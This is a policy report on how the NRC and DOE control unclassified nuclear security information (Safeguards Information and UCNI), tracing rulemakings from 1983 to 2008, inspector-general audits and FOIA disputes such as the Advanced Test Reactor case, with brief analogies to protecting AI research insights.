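Routine access is quick, which is useful when thousands of people work on a weapons program, but it weakens DOE's control over the information. DOE's rules do not require anyone to keep a list of recipients, so after a document has changed hands several times, DOE may not know who has it. Each transfer also depends on one employee's judgment that the next person qualifies.

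### Storage, mail and computers

The NRC has two levels of SGI handling. The stricter level applies to power reactors, fuel plants, spent fuel storage and large quantities of weapons-usable material. The lighter level, in eCFR's *§ 73.23 Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling*, applies to research reactors and other non-power reactors if they hold less dangerous quantities of nuclear material. SGI that fits neither description falls under the stricter level by default. Both levels require the same background checks and differ mainly in how people must store and process the information.

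| | SGI | SGI, Modified Handling | UCNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Need to know, FBI check and trustworthiness finding | Same as SGI | Need to know and a qualifying job or role |
| Storage | Locked security container | Locked drawer or cabinet | Locked desk drawer or cabinet, or a secured area |
| Mail | Two sealed envelopes, with no security marking on the outer one | Same as SGI | One opaque envelope, for the addressee only |
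| Computer | Isolated from any network that unauthorized people can use | Facility's computer, with a password or encryption | Any system that meets federal security guidance |

Most of these measures are cheap. A steel filing cabinet with a locking bar and an approved padlock counts as a security container for SGI if it is in a controlled building, and so does a safe-deposit box at a bank. Holders can send SGI by first-class mail or by a commercial delivery company that tracks its packages. They can copy it without asking the originator, but must make no more copies than they need.

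Some SGI also has a time limit. The schedule of a spent fuel shipment stops being SGI ten days after the last shipment in the series. Under Modified Handling, the holder of a shipment schedule can remove the controls two days after delivery, or as soon as the shipment leaves if news coverage has already revealed it. Other SGI stays restricted until it no longer meets the criteria, and the holder must involve the NRC or whoever made the original determination in that decision.

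The computer rule is the most burdensome. Staff must process SGI at the stricter level on a stand-alone computer that they start from a removable drive, and they must lock the drive away after use. This works for a security plan that a few people consult occasionally. It works poorly for a company that is still designing a reactor and wants its engineers to plan security along with the rest of the design. It would work even worse for an algorithmic insight, which AI engineers might use every day in code that runs on thousands of connected chips.

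The NRC now largely agrees that the rule is too strict. In its June 2026 proposal, the NRC acknowledged that it had historically expected people to treat SGI "more like classified information". It called the current restrictions inconsistent with SGI's unclassified status and with the threats that plants face. The proposal would let people view SGI on networked computers while the files stay on a protected central system. They could also discuss it over commercial encrypted voice systems without getting NRC approval for the encryption.

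The public had until July 27, 2026 to comment. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the presidential order behind the proposal asked for final rules by November 2026. The NRC does not appear to have issued this final rule, so the stand-alone requirement still applies.

### How the burden compares with a clearance

The NRC has two clearances, "Q" and "L", and a person's clearance must be at or above the level of the information. A company whose staff handle classified information under an NRC license also needs a facility clearance, a separate approval of the organization. The company must then follow both the NRC's rules and the government's manual for protecting classified information in industry.

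SGI avoids most of this because the company needs no facility clearance and can usually complete the background check and decide on access itself. UCNI's rules are even less demanding, since an eligible colleague can get a document as soon as an Authorized Individual agrees that the colleague needs it. The 30-day period for limited access is the only deadline either agency's rules set for an access decision.

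The rules save effort mostly in deciding who gets access. Someone who handles SGI every day still has to work with locked containers and isolated computers. An AI company's choice between the two models would depend on which problems it wanted to avoid. SGI-style rules would spare new employees a government investigation but could slow down their daily work. UCNI-style rules would interfere less with the work but provide little protection against a dishonest colleague.

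### Where the two categories stand within CUI

Formally, SGI and UCNI are both CUI categories, but each keeps its own rules within the program. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry for SGI lists it as "Specified", which means that the category's own laws or regulations set handling requirements in place of the program's standard ones. An agency that uses CUI markings would label an SGI document "CUI//SP-SGI". The Department of Defense requires UCNI documents to carry the category's full name at the bottom of every page, in addition to the section 148 warning.

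The NRC has apparently not joined the CUI program yet. It published a CUI policy in November 2021 and planned to adopt the program on November 1, 2023. In April 2023, it announced a delay on its *Controlled Unclassified Information Program (CUI)* page, without a new date, to give itself more time to prepare and to reduce the burden on its staff and outside parties. The agency's *Information Security* page, last reviewed in September 2025, still describes the older internal program that CUI is meant to replace.

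The delay makes little practical difference to SGI, because the NRC has said all its SGI regulations will remain in force after the move. The June 2026 proposal would change more. Its security standard for viewing SGI over a network is the one the government already uses for CUI on contractors' computers, so the NRC may adopt CUI-style controls for SGI before it adopts CUI.

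## What the public rulemakings of 1983 to 2008 changed

DOE's first draft of the UCNI rule, published in April 1983, was much broader than the rule now in force. DOE revised the draft in August 1984 after many protests and adopted a final version in April 1985. It later raised the maximum fine but made few other changes until 2007, when it proposed a rewrite that took effect in December 2008. Because DOE had to publish each draft and consider the comments, there is a good record of where officials first set the limits of the category and which objections led them to change those limits.

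### The draft of April 1983

Section 148 lets DOE restrict information on only three subjects, and only if it finds a particular kind of harm. Two provisions of the draft would have made those limits easy to avoid. One defined nuclear material as "any material that the secretary determines to be nuclear material". Security measures for nuclear material are among the three subjects, so the Secretary could have widened that subject by declaring another substance nuclear. Under the other provision, nothing in the rule would have stopped the Secretary or a delegate from designating "information not specifically described in this regulation" as UCNI.

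Section 148 would still have bound the Secretary, and a court could have overturned a designation that went beyond it. But someone would first have had to learn of the designation and sue. Until then, nobody could have known what the rule covered by reading it.

The draft also limited access to people who needed the information for official duties. It had no procedure for outside experts or local residents to request access.

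### Who objected, and why

According to *DOE proposal to restrict nuclear information strongly opposed*, an October 1983 news report in *Physics Today*, the draft drew protests from academics, librarians, environmentalists, labor leaders, state officials and members of Congress.

Eighteen Democratic senators and representatives, including Gary Hart, wrote to Energy Secretary Donald Hodel. They argued that Congress had authorized only minimum restrictions, while DOE was giving itself "sweeping powers to withhold a whole new category of information". They feared that DOE would withhold or delay documents that people needed for lawsuits, regulatory hearings and public debates. They also complained that the Secretary could punish violators without court review. That complaint can only have applied to fines, because a prison sentence requires a criminal trial.

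The universities worried that the rule would cover material they already taught and owned. Gerald Lieberman, a vice provost at Stanford, wrote that the definition seemed to include much of what students learned in physics, electrical engineering and materials science, and might even extend to political science courses on arms control. He also feared that the rule would cover an "unknowable subset" of the some 5 million volumes in Stanford's research libraries.

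Sheldon Steinbach, the American Council on Education's lawyer, explained why this was a practical problem as well as a matter of principle. DOE meant to control some information it had already released, without going back to mark the documents. A university would have had to work out for itself which of its holdings contained UCNI, and could have faced penalties for lending one that did.

Sandra Peterson, a documents librarian, testified for the American Library Association in August 1983 that 35 academic libraries received technical reports from DOE's information center in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the Association of College & Research Libraries. The collection had more than 300,000 microfiche (sheets of film holding miniature pages) and grew by 30,000 a year. Several thousand other libraries bought individual reports. An unknown number of these documents contained UCNI, and the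 draft did not mention libraries.

Even a specialist would have struggled to sort such a collection, because information the government called secret could be in an ordinary reference book. During the *Progressive* case, according to *Physics Today*, the defense pointed out that two of the three hydrogen bomb concepts the government was calling secret were in the diary of President Eisenhower's secretary. Eisenhower's presidential library had opened the diary to the public in 1977. The same two concepts had appeared since 1970 in an *Encyclopedia Americana* article by Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the bomb.

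The National Archives, which kept thousands of documents on nuclear energy, told DOE that reviewing large quantities of records already open to the public would be "an impossible burden". It also thought that protecting a category of information before defining it was bad policy.

State governments and workers objected for a different reason: they used the information to protect people. South Carolina's health department had recently used data about DOE's Savannah River plant to document serious environmental damage, and it feared losing access. Nevada's energy department thought the rule could hide the radiation exposure records of workers at the nuclear test site. It also worried about claims against the government by southern Nevadans exposed to radiation from above-ground tests, and about whether the state could learn of high-level defense waste passing through it. Robert Goss, president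 of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union, testified that the rule seemed designed to stop workers and their families from protecting themselves against radiation. His union would go to court or lobby Congress if DOE adopted the draft unchanged.

Fred Millar of the Environmental Policy Institute suggested limiting the category to detailed security measures for a particular facility or shipment. This is close to what section 147 lets the NRC restrict. DOE could not have agreed without excluding the design information and declassified weapons data that Congress had deliberately included in section 148.

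These comments are good evidence of the harms that informed people could foresee from the draft's wording, but not of how often those harms would have occurred, because the rule had not yet taken effect. Opponents also had good reason to read the draft as broadly as its wording allowed. South Carolina's objection is more persuasive than most because the state could name a way it had already used the information.

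### DOE's defense and Davies's testimony

For months, DOE officials told critics they had misunderstood the rule's scope. In July 1983 the officials partly gave in, postponing the rule and scheduling hearings in Washington, Denver and Chicago.

F. Charles Gilbert, a DOE deputy assistant secretary, defended the draft at the hearings. He argued that terrorists were becoming more sophisticated and might try to build a nuclear explosive or sabotage a plant. He said that people with the necessary knowledge would review information before DOE restricted it, and that the rule would apply only to information that the government had produced or controlled and that could help someone commit theft, sabotage or a similar act. He also said DOE did not intend to restrict material that had already spread widely, and promised that the final rule would give clearer instructions.

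The rule Gilbert described was much narrower than the one DOE had published. He may well have been sincere about DOE's plans, but the critics were right to judge the draft by its text, because an official's assurance at a hearing does not bind the next Secretary.

Thomas Davies, a retired rear admiral, went further than most critics and argued that publishing sensitive information could improve security. He was a former assistant director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency who sat on the board of the Nuclear Control Institute, a nonprofit. He recalled that several years earlier, *The New York Times* had used FOIA to make DOE disclose how much nuclear material commercial processing plants could not account for. He said the disclosure led to better methods of controlling and tracking the material. He credited public reports by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government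 for Congress, with similar improvements in the protection of weapons material.

Davies accepted that the government should keep some of this information secret, but he thought officials often withheld information because that was the easiest way to avoid embarrassment and public pressure. He also thought the security benefits of disclosure outweighed the risks "in many cases".

*Physics Today* gives no figures from Davies for the improvements, and DOE might have tightened its controls anyway once it knew about the shortfalls. His explanation is still plausible, because a manager who expects to read about missing material in the newspaper has a strong reason to find it. The main argument against his view is that a thief could use a published shortfall figure to learn whether a plant had noticed a theft. DOE's final rule allowed officials to consider whether information would help a criminal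 measure the success of a theft, but it left them to decide whether shortfall figures were UCNI.

A speed-up metric, which both regulators and rivals could use, would raise a similar problem.

### What DOE conceded in 1984 and 1985

DOE published its revised proposal on August 3, 1984. The Association of College & Research Libraries reported several changes that addressed librarians' concerns. DOE now said it would not retrieve or control documents that had already spread widely, for example to a public or university library. Libraries would not have to review or restrict unmarked documents, even ones they suspected the rule covered. DOE also agreed to release the harmless parts of documents that contained UCNI. It created "special access", now called limited access, for people outside the government. Peterson had asked for something similar in 1983.

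Peterson testified again in September 1984. She still questioned letting an agency restrict unclassified information, but she commended DOE for taking a realistic approach. She also asked DOE to send its quarterly report on the use of section 148 to federal depository libraries, where the public could read it. The final rule instead made the report available only on request.

DOE's final rule, published in the Federal Register on April 22, 1985, turned the promise to libraries into a formal exemption for widely disseminated documents. It also addressed Steinbach's objection about liability by defining unauthorized dissemination as passing on information from a document that a Reviewing Official had determined to contain UCNI and that carried the required marking. A university could therefore lend an unmarked report without guessing whether DOE would consider it sensitive.

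DOE replaced both open-ended provisions. The Secretary could still declare another substance to be nuclear material, but only if people used it to make, test or use nuclear weapons and someone who acquired it without authorization could do significant harm by using it as a contaminant or to help build an illegal weapon. Even then, information about the substance did not automatically become UCNI.

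DOE replaced the power to designate information that the rule did not describe with seven conditions that every type of information had to meet. One limited the category to government information, as Gilbert had promised. Another barred officials from restricting information for certain purposes, such as preventing embarrassment, one of the abuses Davies had warned about.

Several of the rule's exemptions also match the objections raised in 1983. They cover basic scientific information, radiation exposure data, information used to protect workers from occupational hazards, and information about public health and the environment. The match is close enough that the comments probably led to at least some of these exemptions.

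But the states and the union did not get everything they wanted. The exemptions for worker safety and the environment did not apply to information that revealed an exploitable weakness or a design element that was UCNI. South Carolina could expect to get measurements of pollution from the Savannah River plant, but perhaps not a drawing of the equipment that had leaked. Nevada had asked about high-level defense waste, but the rule exempted only shipments of low-level or commercially generated waste. State officials could have routine access to restricted details about other shipments if they needed them for their work, but residents along the route could not.

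Universities remained unhappy about secrecy rules in general. According to *The introduction to the Shattuck report*, The Harvard Crimson's introduction to a Harvard study of these rules, the government was extending them to research in fields such as cryptography and nuclear energy, even research it did not fund. That criticism fits Restricted Data better than the final UCNI rule, which did not cover privately generated knowledge.

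### How the 2008 rule narrowed the category

On September 14, 2007, DOE published a proposal in the Federal Register to rewrite the rule. One stated aim was "to prevent overly-broad application of UCNI controls". This is stronger evidence of overuse than the 1983 comments because it came from the agency that ran the program, after more than twenty years of experience. But DOE gave no count of documents that officials had wrongly restricted, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

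The most common error DOE identified was that many Reviewing Officials tried to apply the adverse effect test themselves, when they were supposed to compare documents with written guidance. The 1985 rule had divided the work between two kinds of official, an arrangement that was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003). Controlling Officials, who were senior managers or their delegates, applied the test to types of information and put the results into the guidance that Reviewing Officials were meant to use.

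A Reviewing Official with a worrying document would naturally ask whether it was dangerous, not just whether it matched an entry in the guidance. But that defeats the purpose of the guidance, which is to keep decisions consistent. DOE therefore abolished the position of Controlling Official and reserved the test for danger for the Secretary or the Secretary's designee.

A second problem was a stamp that read, in part, "May contain Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information". The 1985 rule let anyone who suspected that a document contained UCNI stamp it before sending it to a Reviewing Official. Employees with access to UCNI had to use the stamp in some situations, including before they sent a suspect document outside their organization. DOE had intended the stamp to protect documents on their way to review, but found "widespread misuse".

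The 2008 rule banned the stamp but did not lift restrictions on documents that already had it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information markings on documents or material*, everyone must still treat such a document as UCNI until an official determines otherwise. A harmless report carelessly stamped in 1990 can therefore remain restricted today because nobody has asked for a review.

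DOE also narrowed the category. The 1985 rule had not defined production and utilization facilities, although two of the three subjects in section 148 depend on those terms. The new rule defined both with lists of equipment that DOE called "definitive", meaning that officials could add to them only by amending the rule. Some entries are broad, such as "Government research reactors", but a contractor can read the whole list. Closed lists work well for enrichment plants and reactors, which change slowly, but a closed list of AI techniques would need amending much more often.

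A facility's status depended mainly on whether it had ever produced or used special nuclear material. The Pantex Plant in Texas qualified as a utilization facility because it used such material to make weapons. The Kansas City Plant did not, because it made nonnuclear electronic and mechanical parts. Some documents there could presumably still be UCNI if they contained declassified weapons data, which UCNI covers separately.

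DOE also decided that storing nuclear material was not the same as using it. In the explanation published with its proposal, DOE said that UCNI controls therefore could not apply to the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada or to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for defense waste in New Mexico. The 1985 rule had already exempted the New Mexico site, except for information about its security. One commenter asked why the rule's own text did not exclude storage sites. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register on June 10, 2008, DOE replied that it saw no need to list examples of what its definitions left out.

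The 1985 rule let the Secretary declare a substance to be nuclear material because someone might use it as a "hazardous environmental contaminant". In principle that included toxic materials that were not radioactive, so DOE added the word "radioactive".

DOE's attempt to simplify the adverse effect test probably achieved less. It introduced two terms and stated that information outside both would fail the test:

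- "essential technology-related information", meaning technical information whose release could significantly increase the likelihood of illegal production of a nuclear weapon
- "exploitable security-related information", meaning information whose release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage

DOE expected these definitions to remove ambiguity, but they mostly repeat the words of section 148. They also use "could" alone, which is weaker than Congress's phrase, "could reasonably be expected to". The difference may not matter much, since the 2008 rule also kept the full statutory test. But DOE dropped a more concrete passage from the 1985 rule that listed ways information might help a criminal, such as in choosing a target or planning the crime.

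### Where the 2008 rule widened control

DOE presented the rewrite mainly as a clarification, but several changes increased what it could restrict.

| | 1985 rule | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Defense programs | Activities and facilities that support nuclear weapons work | Activities and facilities capable of supporting it |
| Publicly available documents | Exempt if they have been widely disseminated | Exempt if people can still find them |
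| Worker safety, public health and the environment | Exempt, unless the information reveals a weakness or design element that is UCNI | No separate exemption |
| Waste shipments | Exempt if the waste is low-level or commercially generated | Exempt if the waste is low-level |
| Unauthorized dissemination | Passing on information from a reviewed and marked document | Passing on UCNI, with no mention of a marking |

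The change to the definition of defense programs let DOE protect information about inactive programs. DOE's example was gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium that the government no longer used for weapons. Information about the equipment could still help another country or a terrorist group, so the change is reasonable. But it also makes the category more permanent, because closing a program is no longer a reason to expect the release of its documents.

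The change for old documents partly reversed the concession to libraries. DOE gave the hypothetical example of a report it had sent to a university library in 1960 that nobody could now find there or anywhere else. Under the new rule, DOE could restrict its own copies. DOE said it had never meant to exempt such documents, although it described the existing exemption as covering a document that had been widely disseminated "at any time". Historians are the most likely to lose from this change, since the government may have the only surviving copy.

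Two commenters persuaded DOE to clarify or soften this part of the rule. One worried that a determined criminal might get a librarian to track down an old report. DOE answered that it could not protect a report as UCNI if anyone could find it at a library, with or without help. The other pointed out that the draft did not mention documents in depository libraries or government technical information services, and DOE added them to its examples of publicly available material.

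DOE deleted the exemptions for worker safety, public health and the environment because, it said, its new definitions of facilities made them unnecessary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information exempt from being Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* now lists four exemptions, none of them for safety or the environment in general. The practical loss may be small, because the old exemptions did not cover anything that revealed a sensitive design or weakness, and other safety information would usually fail the adverse effect test anyway. But a worker who wants a safety report can no longer cite a provision saying that safety information is normally exempt.

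The new definition of unauthorized dissemination could matter more. Read literally, it removes the protection that had answered Steinbach, because passing on an unmarked document that contains UCNI might now count as negligent. DOE would probably find negligence hard to prove, since the person would have had little warning.

DOE discussed only a few comments in 2008. None objected to these two changes, and most concerned wording or penalties. One commenter suggested lowering the threshold for restriction by deleting "significant" from the adverse effect test. DOE refused because Congress had set that standard.

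The contrast with 1983 does not prove the later changes were harmless. The first draft would have made thousands of libraries responsible for policing their own shelves, which gave them a strong reason to respond. By 2007, DOE estimated that fewer than five federal entities had access to UCNI, though each might share it with contractors. Few people outside the program would have had reason to read a technical amendment closely enough to notice a missing exemption.

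### The NRC's rulemakings

The NRC issued its first SGI rule in 1981 and replaced it in 2008. The NRC had less room than DOE to define its category too broadly, because section 147 limited SGI to detailed security measures and the location of vital equipment. Rules about individual plants' alarms and guards also posed little threat to university libraries.

The NRC's later rulemaking increased control. In February 2005 it proposed to amend thirteen parts of the Code of Federal Regulations to protect SGI from inadvertent release and unauthorized disclosure. The resulting 2008 rule extended SGI requirements to licensees and materials that the earlier regulations had not covered. DOE, by contrast, was trying that year to stop officials from overusing UCNI.

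The two agencies were responding to different problems. DOE had found that its own staff misunderstood a complicated system. The NRC was adjusting its rules to greater fear of terrorism after September 2001, which it could do within the subjects Congress had already listed.

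## What audits and disputes show about use and overuse

When DOE rewrote its UCNI rule in 2008, it admitted that officials had applied the label too broadly but did not say how often. Audits and disputes show in more detail how officials at both agencies used their powers, but neither can show how often officials overused the UCNI label. Auditors look at ordinary practice, but they have mostly asked whether the agencies protect restricted documents well enough, and seldom whether the documents should have been restricted. People who sue do challenge the restrictions, but only on the documents they most want to see, which are unlikely to be typical.

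### The NRC's audits of its own program

*Audit of NRC's Protection of Safeguards Information* (2012), by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General, followed up an earlier audit, which an NRC list dates to January 8, 2004. In 2004 the auditors found that the benefit of having a Safeguards Information (SGI) program was unclear, that no central authority ran it, and that NRC staff and licensees' representatives had sometimes released SGI to people who should not have seen it.

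The finding that the benefit was unclear is the most serious for anyone who wants to copy the category, because it casts doubt on whether a layer between classified and ordinary sensitive information is worth having. But the finding leaves open the possibility that there was a benefit, which would have been hard to show when nobody ran the program. The 2012 auditors did not return to the question. They set out to determine whether the NRC adequately protected SGI, which assumes that SGI is worth protecting.

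For the 2012 audit, auditors worked at NRC headquarters from September 2011 to January 2012. They read the rules and training materials, interviewed officials, combined several offices' records of mishandled SGI, and phoned 46 employees whom the NRC had authorized to decide what was SGI. They credited the agency with writing a directive specifically for SGI and putting one office in charge, but found that the NRC still did not know how often it lost control of SGI.

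The NRC calls any failure to protect SGI properly, such as leaving it on a desk, a "release", even if nobody unauthorized sees the document. Several directives told staff to report releases to different combinations of five offices. Four of the five kept records, but the office in charge of the SGI program did not. The auditors found 95 separate releases between March 2005 and October 2011, 91 of which appeared in only one office's records.

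The yearly count rose from 8 in 2007 to 23 in 2008, but the whole increase may reflect better recordkeeping rather than a decline in security. Of the 23, 15 appear only in the files of the division that handles building security, and those files have no entries for earlier years. Without them, the 2008 count would also have been 8.

Employees reported 56 of the releases on the day they happened, but took more than a month to report 10 and more than 100 days to report 4. The total of 95 over six and a half years includes only releases that staff noticed and reported. The auditors did not estimate how many documents or people the program involved, so nobody can calculate a rate.

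The list of people who could designate SGI was also unreliable. Of the 46 employees the auditors telephoned, 16 did not know they were on it and 21 had never designated anything. One was a full-time student who no longer worked in any NRC office. Another 137 people could act as designators in the NRC's electronic document system although they were not on the certified list. The agency found training records for 17 of them and removed that ability from the other 120.

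These errors make both missed and unnecessary markings more likely. A designator who has forgotten the training may miss a sensitive drawing or restrict a harmless one to be safe. The NRC required no refresher course, whereas DOE makes its Reviewing Officials pass their test again at least every three years. The auditors did not test a sample of marked documents, so they could not say how often designators were wrong.

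The auditors' third concern was how people outside the NRC get access to SGI. In May 2011 an outsider who wanted to comment on a draft technical document asked to see some of the SGI behind it. The employee responsible for the material had long experience in security but could find no instructions for handling the request. She consulted the agency's lawyers and security managers, then asked the outsider to sign a confidentiality agreement and read the material only at headquarters. No statute or regulation required the agreement. The security office told the auditors that the existing rules were clear enough, but when asked to describe the steps, its staff could only say that employees had to follow the regulation.

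The auditors worried that a less careful employee might give the wrong person access. It seems at least as likely that an employee would refuse someone who should have access, since an employee with no procedure for granting it could be blamed for a leak.

A later report, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Safeguards Information Local Area Network and Electronic Safe*, found inconsistent access rights in the electronic system that stores SGI. The office recommended letting the person responsible for each folder, instead of branch chiefs, decide who needed it, and reviewing users' access periodically. Need to know is the main limit on sharing SGI among people who have passed the background check, so access rights that don't follow it undo much of the rule.

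### An unauthorized reviewer at Los Alamos

In June 2021, an anonymous complainant alleged that an employee of the contractor that runs Los Alamos National Laboratory had posed as a reviewer for more than a year. The complainant cited a document the employee had marked as UCNI in February 2020. The DOE Office of Inspector General investigated, and its report, *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022), confirmed that the employee had no authority to act as a reviewer.

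The laboratory found five documents that the employee had reviewed. An authorized reviewer checked them and agreed with every marking. The employee had apparently made an honest mistake. A manager had shown them an unofficial list of reviewers with their name on it, and they thought a course on classifying emails had qualified them. They also admitted skipping the material in the annual security training and going straight to the test.

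The inspectors learned more about the checks on UCNI decisions than about the accuracy of those decisions, because they reviewed only five documents, all marked by one person. Los Alamos had two online systems that would send a document only to an authorized reviewer, but staff did not have to use them for purely internal documents. The laboratory's annual check of marking decisions also left out many internal documents. If a reviewer wrongly marked an internal report as UCNI, the marking might not be checked again until someone outside the laboratory asked for the report.

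DOE evaluators found in 2017 that the classification office at Los Alamos had too few people to train and keep track of its reviewers. The deficiency was still open in 2019, when survey respondents repeatedly described the office as overworked and understaffed. DOE was not satisfied that it had been fixed until August 2021. Los Alamos is one of the government's main weapons laboratories, so smaller sites may have had at least as much trouble.

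### The Advanced Test Reactor case

The best-documented dispute over UCNI concerns the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, which DOE described as the world's largest and most powerful test reactor. In 2005 two advocacy groups, Keep Yellowstone Nuclear Free and the Environmental Defense Institute, and an individual, David McCoy, used FOIA to request records about the reactor's safety. The groups' separate suit against DOE's program to keep the reactor running led to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order*.

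DOE released many documents but withheld descriptions of possible accidents and assessments of their consequences. The requesters sued in federal court in Wyoming. The Department of Justice's *Defendants' Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2009) lists the four records still in dispute by September 2007: a chapter of the reactor's main safety report, the 1998 version of that chapter, a hazard assessment for emergency planning, and an engineering file on breaks in the coolant pipes.

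DOE first relied on two FOIA exemptions unrelated to the Atomic Energy Act. One covered internal records that could help people get around the law, and the other covered law enforcement records whose release might endanger someone. The court rejected both in an opinion that the Department of Justice's summary of *Keep Yellowstone Nuclear Free v. DOE* dates to September 24, 2007. The judge found that the records were not internal enough for the first exemption and did not come from an investigation, which he thought the second required.

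The judge was still worried about sabotage, so he read the records in private and questioned the laboratory's experts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order Requiring Production of Withheld Documents* (2009), dated September 14, gave DOE ten days to hand over the records. DOE could delete the locations and identifying labels of certain equipment, but only where this would not meaningfully interfere with the requesters' analysis. It also had to explain each deletion in a sealed log. If the requesters successfully challenged a deletion, DOE would have 48 hours to produce the missing text.

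The clerk did not file the order until September 28. DOE obtained a 60-day delay, which the requesters did not oppose, and on October 13 it told the court that parts of the records were now UCNI. Because section 148 prohibits disclosing UCNI, DOE could claim FOIA Exemption 3, which it had not previously claimed in the case.

DOE conceded that it had not previously treated these records as UCNI and had not treated any information about the reactor as UCNI since 1992. After losing in court, it had asked Karl Hugo, its classification officer in Idaho, to reassess the risk. On his recommendation, a headquarters office added a topic to the UCNI guidance. The topic covered detailed information about the design or location of the reactor's pipes, valves, wiring and similar equipment, if sabotaging that equipment could do serious damage. Hugo then went through the four records line by line and decided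 which passages fell under the new topic.

DOE's rules separate writing guidance from reviewing documents, but here the same official proposed the topic and applied it, and he knew which passages DOE wanted to keep. The guidance could therefore hardly serve as an independent check on his answer, though his answer was not necessarily wrong.

The Department of Justice argued that the records met all five conditions for UCNI. To show that the reactor was part of an atomic energy defense program, it cited the definition that covers facilities "capable of" using material suitable for weapons. DOE had adopted that wording in the 2008 rule after losing the 2007 ruling. DOE might not have needed the change, since it had apparently treated information about the reactor as UCNI before 1992. The rule's list of utilization facilities also includes government research reactors, so DOE did not have to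 argue at length that this one qualified.

For the adverse effect test, DOE relied partly on a January 2007 declaration by Joel Trent, who ran the laboratory's emergency management program. Trent explained that a safety report describes how a small accident could start, which equipment would contain it, and what would make it worse. An attacker could therefore use the report as instructions. One withheld passage described the damage from dropping a cask, a heavy container for reactor fuel. Another record would have helped an attacker choose the pipes whose failure would drain the most coolant.

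DOE now withheld less than it had at first but more than the judge had allowed. The deletions covered more than locations and labels, and DOE had made them "without regard to" whether they would impede the requesters' review.

The court never ruled on the new designation. The parties settled and the court dismissed the case, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Controls on Unclassified Info Invoked to Evade FOIA* (2010). The requesters accepted the UCNI deletions, received about 1,100 pages on the reactor's safety problems and declared victory. The case therefore leaves open whether an agency that loses a FOIA case can then defeat the judgment by designating the records.

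### Whether DOE broke its own rule

The timing looks bad for DOE. By January 2007 its own witness was warning that the records could help saboteurs, but DOE did not designate them as UCNI until it had lost on its other grounds. Designation brings storage and handling requirements, which DOE acknowledged would be new for the records. So for more than two years, DOE had told a judge that the records were dangerous but had not applied UCNI's protections to its own copies.

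DOE said that it had stopped reprocessing spent fuel in 1992, the activity that worried its security experts most, and had seen no need to keep treating information about the reactor as UCNI. It had also assumed that FOIA would exempt the information anyway. The second reason explains the timing fairly well. An agency that thinks it can already withhold a document has little reason, until a judge rules otherwise, to add a label that makes the document harder to use.

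DOE plainly wanted to prevent a release, but its rule forbids using UCNI controls for that purpose only when the information does not qualify as UCNI. An official who uses the controls to defeat a court order therefore does not break this part of the rule if the information meets the adverse effect test. The rule also forbids using the controls to hide wrongdoing or error, but neither the judge's order nor DOE's motion mentions any violation or mistake that the deletions would have concealed.

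The main question is therefore whether the deleted passages met the test, and DOE had a reasonable case that many did. A description of which pipe to break would help a saboteur more than most documents about a reactor. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, saw good historical reason to suspect such late designations but no specific reason to doubt DOE's good faith here. The requesters' acceptance of the deletions also supports DOE's position, though after more than four years they may also have wanted to end the dispute.

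The judge and DOE applied different standards. The judge limited the deletions so that the requesters could check the safety analysis for themselves. The test in section 148 covers only harm and the minimum restriction needed to prevent it. If nobody can check a reactor's accident analysis without learning how to cause the accident, section 148 favors withholding it, however much the reactor's neighbors would gain from the analysis.

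DOE also asked the judge to defer to its reading of section 148 under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so this argument would be harder to make today. Judges may still give weight to DOE experts' views about sabotage.

### What happened when the group asked again

On June 23, 2010, the Environmental Defense Institute requested more records about the reactor. In February 2011, DOE's Idaho office released a newer edition of the safety report after removing the passages it considered UCNI. The group appealed within DOE, arguing that the public had an overriding right to know about the reactor's hazards.

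In November 2012 a senior security official at DOE headquarters finished reviewing the deletions and concluded that "much of the information" Idaho had withheld as UCNI did not qualify, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Environmental Defense Institute* (2012). He upheld the deletion of design and operating details about the site layout, pumps, piping, valves, power supplies and similar equipment.

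The decision is better evidence of overuse than the lawsuit, because DOE compared a document with its own guidance and found that its staff had withheld too much. But it covers only one document and gives no page count. Some of the disagreement might have come from changes in the guidance after Idaho's review, because the reviewer used the version current in 2012. Idaho's staff may also have been unusually cautious about a reactor that DOE had just fought over in court.

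The appeals office sent the report back to Idaho, which could either release the wrongly withheld passages or look for another FOIA exemption that covered them. By then, two and a half years had passed since the group's request. If a group wants to influence a decision about the reactor, a delay that long can matter as much as a refusal.

The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals also refused to weigh the group's public interest argument. It normally considers whether releasing exempt information would serve the public, but held that it could not do so when a statute prohibits disclosure. An official who decides that a passage is UCNI therefore settles the matter within DOE, even if the passage would be very useful to people living near the reactor. The decision also cites Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, as the reason DOE had to keep withholding the passages. This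 was probably a mistake, but it suggests that officials can easily start to think of UCNI as classified.

### Safeguards Information in licensing disputes

SGI raises a different problem in NRC hearings, where a reactor's opponents may want to use restricted information in their arguments without publishing it. They can get access if they pass the usual checks, but access helps only if the NRC agrees to hold a hearing on the subject.

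San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group in California, ran into this limit when it challenged plans to store spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The NRC had refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the storage site. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled for the group and found that the possibility of an attack was not remote or highly speculative. The NRC then studied the question, relying partly on security information it would not publish, and concluded that an attack would have no significant environmental effect. The group asked for a closed hearing to challenge that conclusion. The NRC refused, and in 2011 the same court upheld the refusal.

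The group had thus forced the NRC to do the analysis but could not test all of it. In the Idaho case, the Department of Justice cited the group's 2006 victory as evidence that terrorist attacks on nuclear sites were a real threat, which it gave as a reason to withhold the test reactor's records. When a court takes the risk of an attack more seriously, the case grows stronger both for studying that risk and for keeping the study secret.

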